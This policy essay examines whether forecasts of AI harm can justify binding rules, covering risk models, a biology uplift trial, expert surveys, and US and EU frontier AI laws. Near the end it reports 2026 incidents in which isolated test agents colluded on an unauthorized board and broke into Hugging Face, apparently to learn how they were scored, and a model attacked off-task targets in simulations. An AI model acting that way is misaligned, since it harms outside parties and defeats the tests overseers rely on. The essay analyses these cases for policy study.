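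The range is therefore about $0.9 million to $117 million. If all the errors go the same way, the factor is 3^5, or 243, and the range is about $41,000 to $2.4 billion. The errors are probably not independent, because a more capable model may increase the number of able attackers, their chance of success and the damage all at once.

The most detailed published example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They built nine models of different cyberattacks and divided each attack into standard steps, from gaining access to causing damage. For each model they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting loss. Then they ran many simulations, as the analysts at Yucca Mountain did.

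The crucial inputs connect AI to those quantities. Barrett and colleagues asked experts what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would mean for each step, and supplemented the answers with estimates from language models acting as experts. They found that AI generally made attacks more effective, though how it did so varied by attack.

The structure is useful because it shows which estimate matters most and what to measure to improve it. But the dollar totals depend on opinions about what benchmark scores mean in practice, and simulating thousands of combinations of those opinions doesn't test them. Language models are a particularly doubtful substitute for experts because they have learned from much the same published material and may share its mistakes.

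### A trial of one link

Researchers have tested one such link with people in a laboratory. A common fear is that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material.

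| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents four people against five, so it shows no benefit from AI. The second difference just missed conventional statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

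This trial is much better evidence than a written test, and it should lower anyone's confidence that a model with a high benchmark score makes a novice dangerous. But it doesn't show that AI gave no help. So few people finished that, by a standard calculation, the results in the first row are compatible with AI nearly tripling the completion rate or cutting it by three-quarters. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year out of date, and its results don't cover people who already have laboratory training.

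In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and a partner tested an existing model and found that it already had.

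The experts were therefore wrong about the capability. It is unknown whether they were right that it would raise the epidemic risk fivefold, because nobody has observed the risk itself. The Hong trial suggests that the effect through novices was modest at the time.

### Asking experts

Surveys are the easiest way to get a number where no data exist, but the wording of the question can greatly change the answer. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when they were asked about every occupation instead of every task.

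An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, and if anything the occupations should come first. The 69-year gap means at least one of the answers is not a considered forecast. The first date had been 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

Survey answers about catastrophe are also inconsistent. The median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. Another group, asked specifically about that outcome being caused by people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The survey shows that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but not whether the right figure is 5% or 0.5%.

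In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by holding a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). Participants spent months debating their forecasts and could revise them. The median expert on AI still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

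The institute now also runs a panel that regularly answers new questions, so it can score the same people over several years. In its first results, in late 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. This looks very cautious compared with the AI Futures group's latest forecast. Because the panel's forecasts can be scored, it will eventually be possible to tell which group was closer.

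### The record on capabilities

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025.

The participants in the 2022 tournament did little better. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked their predictions on four AI questions that had been settled. On average, experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI did it in July 2025.

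People who study AI full time have made the same mistake more recently. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15. Within two months, she judged this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours. However, METR's measurements became unreliable at 16 hours and most of her range lay above that, so METR's old tests could not have given her a clear score in December either.

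The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised forecasters. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least at first, by predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to a preliminary 75%. An advance predicted to take 24 months would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%.

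The forecasters graded their own predictions, but their method gave a lower result in February (65%) than averaging over individual predictions would have (75%). The grade covers measurable quantities such as benchmark scores. Their claim that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule is harder to verify. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario, so a single overall pace no longer describes how the forecast is doing.

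Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. Zvi reports in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 after publishing the scenario. By the end of 2025 his median for automated coding was late 2029, and in April 2026 it was mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance that a more demanding milestone, an AI that could replace all human researchers, would be reached before 2029. In November he and his colleagues expected it in 2027.

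The milestones differ, so these dates don't form a single series. Good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but someone who read only one of these updates couldn't have known how soon the next would overturn it. Other close observers still disagree after reading the same METR report. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

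Forecasters underestimated AI scores on tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. The evidence on messy, real work is newer and more mixed, and such work probably matters more to many predictions of harm, so this record doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

None of these scores applies to a forecast that AI will kill a large part of humanity. A common way to score a probability is to square the difference between it and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001 and the experts' 3% will score 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0.

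Survival would also do little to show which group was right, though it is the only outcome that would leave anyone to score the forecasts. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of 1.03. Someone who began by thinking the groups equally likely to be right would end up only about 51% confident in the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation in its 2022 tournament between people's accuracy on short-term questions, which events over the past three years have settled, and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. These results therefore can't be used to decide whether to trust the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones.

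The incidents of 2026 provided some cases to count, so forecasters can now score predictions of smaller harms, such as the number of break-ins by AI agents in a year. A good record on those predictions would be more relevant than a good record on mathematics problems, but it would not test the step from a costly break-in to a catastrophe. People who agree in their forecasts of costly break-ins can differ by a factor of ten in their forecasts of catastrophe.

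## Whether AI forecasts can support binding rules

No AI law in Europe or the United States yet depends on a forecast like the superforecasters' 0.38%. The main laws apply to a company once it has trained a model using a certain amount of computation. They mostly require the company to assess the model's dangers, publish its plans for managing them and report accidents.

### What the present laws require

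| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
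| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, plus registration; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

An operation is one step of arithmetic during training. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models, which lawyers call "frontier" models. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

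SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition. Neither text sets a minimum probability for a risk to count as material.

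Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November and that penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois has the same maximum penalties but doesn't let private citizens sue.

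None of the three states has to forecast anything. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. But the company may have to forecast, because its framework must set thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and SB 53 requires the company to "comply with" its framework. If a company promises not to release a model that scores above some level on a weapons test, releasing one that does could break the law, even if the legislature never considered that test. At Merrimack, the state chose the model-derived number that went into an enforceable document, whereas an AI company chooses its own number and can change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

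The EU asks for more modelling. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. Signatories agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate its probability and severity, in words or numbers. They also estimate when they will have an AI model in the next tier of risk, and explain their assumptions. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a forecast of the kind that METR or the AI Futures Project makes. A poor forecast can still meet the requirement if the company explains it well.

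Congress has passed no equivalent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic co-author proposed letting stricter state laws survive.

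### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Developers can estimate the amount before they start:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. If the company then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations to train the model further, the model also falls under the state laws, which count later training towards the total.

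The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures computation rather than danger. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to build today will take about an eighth as many in two years, and a company could build an equally capable one without reaching the threshold. California's legislators allowed for something like this in SB 53, which states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous later and requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

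Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that compute is a poor proxy for risk. They argue that this matters little if companies above a compute threshold only have to register, since the worst result is that some do unnecessary paperwork. That is right about harmless models above the threshold, but it overlooks dangerous ones below it. Covering a harmless model by mistake would also be much more serious if crossing the threshold prevented a company from releasing it.

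### The case against governing by probability

In a 2024 AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They considered the ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic and concluded that none of them works.

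One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer picks. Human extinction by AI has no such reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

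A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Scientists can also use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have had to rely on assumptions, such as that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it wouldn't help them predict whether people could control the machine.

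That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. After months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, as ordinarily scored, can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scores better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

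Giving the forecasters different questions overstates the problem. If both answer the same ones, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 questions (10 divided by the square of the 1% floor). But nobody has answered that many either, so the conclusion still holds.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to legitimacy, saying that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricts the free release of AI models, it owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and an expert's feeling that the risk is 3% doesn't count as one.

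Disagreement among forecasters is less damaging in law than they suggest. In *Huntsman*, the court upheld EPA's cancer estimate even though Texas's was thousands of times lower. Opponents could challenge each step EPA took from the data to its estimate. Regulators also limit radiation at doses too low for anyone to measure the effect. In both cases the public can see how the number was derived from the evidence, which isn't possible for most estimates of extinction risk.

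The weakest part of the essay is its conclusion that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under the essay, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They also leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

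### Replies from forecasters and regulators

Forecasters have replied that an official who calls a risk "negligible" instead of giving a number still has a probability in mind, and that listeners will interpret the word in very different ways. They add that unique events can be forecast usefully. On the prediction site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to about 70% two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Giving numbers also makes it clearer what people disagree about. If one person expects AI to help shut down a power grid within five years and another doesn't, what happens in that time will support one of them.

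These are good reasons for officials to read forecasts, but they don't show that a forecast can justify a costly rule. The Ukraine question had a deadline about a year away and concerned something governments have done many times, so a forecaster's success with it is weak evidence that they can predict extinction accurately.

Casper and colleagues argue instead that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. AI companies have most of the relevant information and little reason to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents can be used as evidence in court. A good safety record can also mislead people, as it did at NASA, where the shuttle *Challenger*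 flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

They therefore distinguish process rules, which govern how a company works, from substantive rules, which limit what it may do. For example, a requirement to list ingredients on a food packet is a process rule, and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 process rules, including registration, risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports.

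The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and a duty to report accidents is plausibly one of them. Legislators who disagree about the danger can also agree on such a duty. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5.

But the evidence that process rules produce helps only if someone can use it. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and gives the public a yearly summary without names. These limits are reasonable, partly because attackers could learn from a detailed report, but they also mean that an outside researcher couldn't use the reports to test a model of AI accidents.

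SB 53 cites a third view, from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for the governor in 2025. The report counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage.

There can be evidence of a danger before it causes any casualties, as the nuclear example shows. But that example is unusually easy, because physicists can derive the blast from laws they have tested in other ways. A simulation of an AI takeover isn't based on such laws, so calling both "modelling" does little to show that the simulation can support binding rules.

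### How AI compares with climate

People who want AI rules based on forecasts often point to climate policy, which also relies on models of conditions nobody has experienced. The two have less in common than that suggests:

| | Global warming | Harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governing theory | Conservation of energy; measured heat absorption by gases | Formulas linking computation to prediction error; none linking it to harm |
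| Checks against the past | Projections graded over decades | A few years of forecasts of capabilities |
| Independent models | Many research groups, with some shared errors | A few groups, several of them relying on METR's data |
| Stable measurements | Temperature, on the same scale since the nineteenth century | Tests that the best models outgrow within a few years |
| Speed of change | 0.27°C a decade | Time horizons that double in months |
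| Who holds the data | Mostly public bodies | Mostly the companies |

The formulas in the first row, known as scaling laws, predict how a model's error in guessing the next token falls as computation grows, and they have held over a wide range. But a small drop in that error may bring a new ability or no noticeable change, and knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict how many people will be hurt.

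Climate models can be audited using the ratio of warming to forcing. The counterpart for AI would be the ability gained per unit of computation, but that changes whenever companies improve their methods. A comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out another difference. Economists can describe a world without climate policy because polluters gain almost nothing from cutting their own emissions. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable even without regulation because customers want products that follow instructions, so nobody can say what the risk would be "without safety measures".

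AI forecasts have a short record, but one has already gone wrong within months. In March 2025, METR reported that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Within nine months, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon more than twice as long as that trend implied. By comparison, Hansen's middle climate scenario was off by only about half after three decades.

AI forecasts have a large advantage over climate forecasts because researchers can test them with experiments. Climate scientists can't run trials on the only planet they have, but AI researchers can give a model to some people and not others, as in the study of novices in a biology laboratory, or place it in a simulated company and observe what it attacks. They can also score a forecast within months. An agency that failed to run such tests would be in the same position as EPA at Lake Erie.

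### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

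In September the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to The Next Web's account, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs would be 97% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

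A company can no longer argue in a European court that an AI attacking strangers unprompted is a "purely hypothetical" risk, the kind that governments may not act on under *Pfizer*. Agents have broken into a real company, cooperated on a large scale and ignored the limits of their task. There is much less evidence for the further steps in a catastrophe, such as resisting shutdown for weeks or causing mass deaths. METR found that the agents attacked the company to learn how their test was scored, which is dangerous but isn't evidence that they want power over people.

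The British figures come from a simulation with safeguards off, so they aren't a forecast of how often the released product will attack anyone. A regulator can still use results like these, because another laboratory could repeat the test.

It is tempting to treat small incidents like small asteroids and extrapolate. Suppose there are ten AI incidents a year that each cost more than $1 million, and that the number falls with size according to:

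incidents per year above loss L = 10 × (L / $1 million)^(−a)

| a | Incidents per year above $1 billion | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.079 | 13 years |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 100 years |
| 1.3 | 0.0013 | 800 years |

Astronomers can estimate the slope for asteroids from thousands of impacts, but the handful of AI incidents is too few to tell a slope of 0.7 from one of 1.3, and companies change the systems every few months. A catastrophe might also happen in a way that never produces small incidents.

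More incident reports would help, but the state laws may not require some of the most useful ones. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Other harm is reportable only once a catastrophic risk has materialized. The Hugging Face attack seems to fall well short of both thresholds. It might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is debatable. A law meant to give early warning should clearly cover an attack by 700 agents, even if nobody was hurt.

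### Four duties, from disclosure to a halt

How good a forecast has to be depends on what the rule demands. Take an AI-assisted epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use, the loss is $1 trillion. With invented costs and effects, the break-even test gives:

| Duty | Yearly cost | Share of the loss prevented | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
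| Disclosure | $20 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| Outside audit | $100 million | 3% | 0.3% |
| Licence above a compute threshold | $5 billion | 20% | 2.5% |
| Halt to training | $500 billion | 90% | 56% |

The biosecurity experts mentioned earlier thought AI could raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. Disclosure and audits would be worth their cost even if the true increase were a third of that. At that lower figure, the licence would be worth its cost only if it also prevented other harms, and the halt would cost far more than it was worth. The test slightly undervalues disclosure, because it leaves out the benefit of learning whether a stricter rule is necessary.

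An agency defending a disclosure rule in court would have to show that the statute allowed the rule, that it had answered objections, and that the risk was plausible. It wouldn't need any of these probabilities, because the incidents of 2026 are enough to show a plausible risk. The legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have already provided the statutory authority.

An audit depends little on forecasts, because the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that only Illinois requires such audits, and Akerman adds that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify compliance. A company could write a weak framework and still pass every year. An auditor who also had to judge whether the framework was good enough would need a tested standard.

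The quality of the forecast starts to matter when a rule requires a licence. If an agency refused to license a model because it took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company could cite *Chemical Manufacturers*, in which EPA lost because its generic model didn't fit a particular chemical. The compute threshold is likewise the same for a system that folds proteins and one that writes advertisements. The agency would need tests of the specific model and evidence that high scores lead to harm in practice. It would also have to address contrary evidence, such as the lack of a clear benefit in the biology trial with novices. It would therefore need demonstrated skill in predicting what people can do with a model over the next few months, which researchers can acquire, but it wouldn't need a probability of extinction.

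Much depends on who has the burden of proof. At Yucca Mountain, the applicant had to persuade the regulator. If an AI company had to show a "reasonable expectation" that its AI system would never contribute to a catastrophe, the lack of validated forecasting models would count against the company, and the licensing requirement might halt development even though nobody had voted for a halt.

### The argument over a halt

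Under the major questions doctrine, a court would probably not let an agency stop all advanced training without clear permission from Congress. Congress could impose a halt itself, since arbitrary-and-capricious review doesn't apply to statutes. The question would then be whether the evidence justified it, and the best argument for a halt starts from the size of the loss.

Suppose a one-year halt costs $500 billion, and researchers use the time to cut the chance of extinction by a twentieth. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, that saves 1.5 million lives on average (0.0038 × 0.05 × 8 billion), worth about $15 trillion. If the experts' 3% is right, it saves 12 million. The halt would be worth its cost even if the true risk were a thirtieth of the superforecasters' estimate. A country can also resume development after an unnecessary halt, but extinction is permanent, and Narayanan and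 Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

On this argument, the eightfold disagreement between the two groups of forecasters hardly matters, but the assumption that a halt lowers the risk by a twentieth does. If a halt raised the risk by a twentieth, it would cause as many deaths as it was supposed to prevent. This could happen if less careful developers abroad catch up, or if chips pile up during the pause and companies then train much larger models all at once. Nobody has a tested model of how rivals would respond, so the forecast has no demonstrated skill at predicting the effect of a halt, which the case for the halt depends on.

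The other objections are also strong. The harms of a halt are certain, and they include delayed medical discoveries. Multiplying a tiny probability by the whole human population can justify almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a minute chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. A halt also needs a condition for ending it, and if that condition is proof of safety, the halt may never end.

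Carrying on is also a gamble on an untested forecast, as supporters of a halt can point out, so the objections don't show that a halt would be a mistake. But a government that orders one imposes a large, certain burden for a benefit that might be negative, and the present evidence isn't good enough to justify that by the standards courts apply to agencies.

A narrower power would be easier to justify. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. An official using that power would need test results for one model rather than a forecast for the whole technology, and the company deploying it could challenge those results in court.
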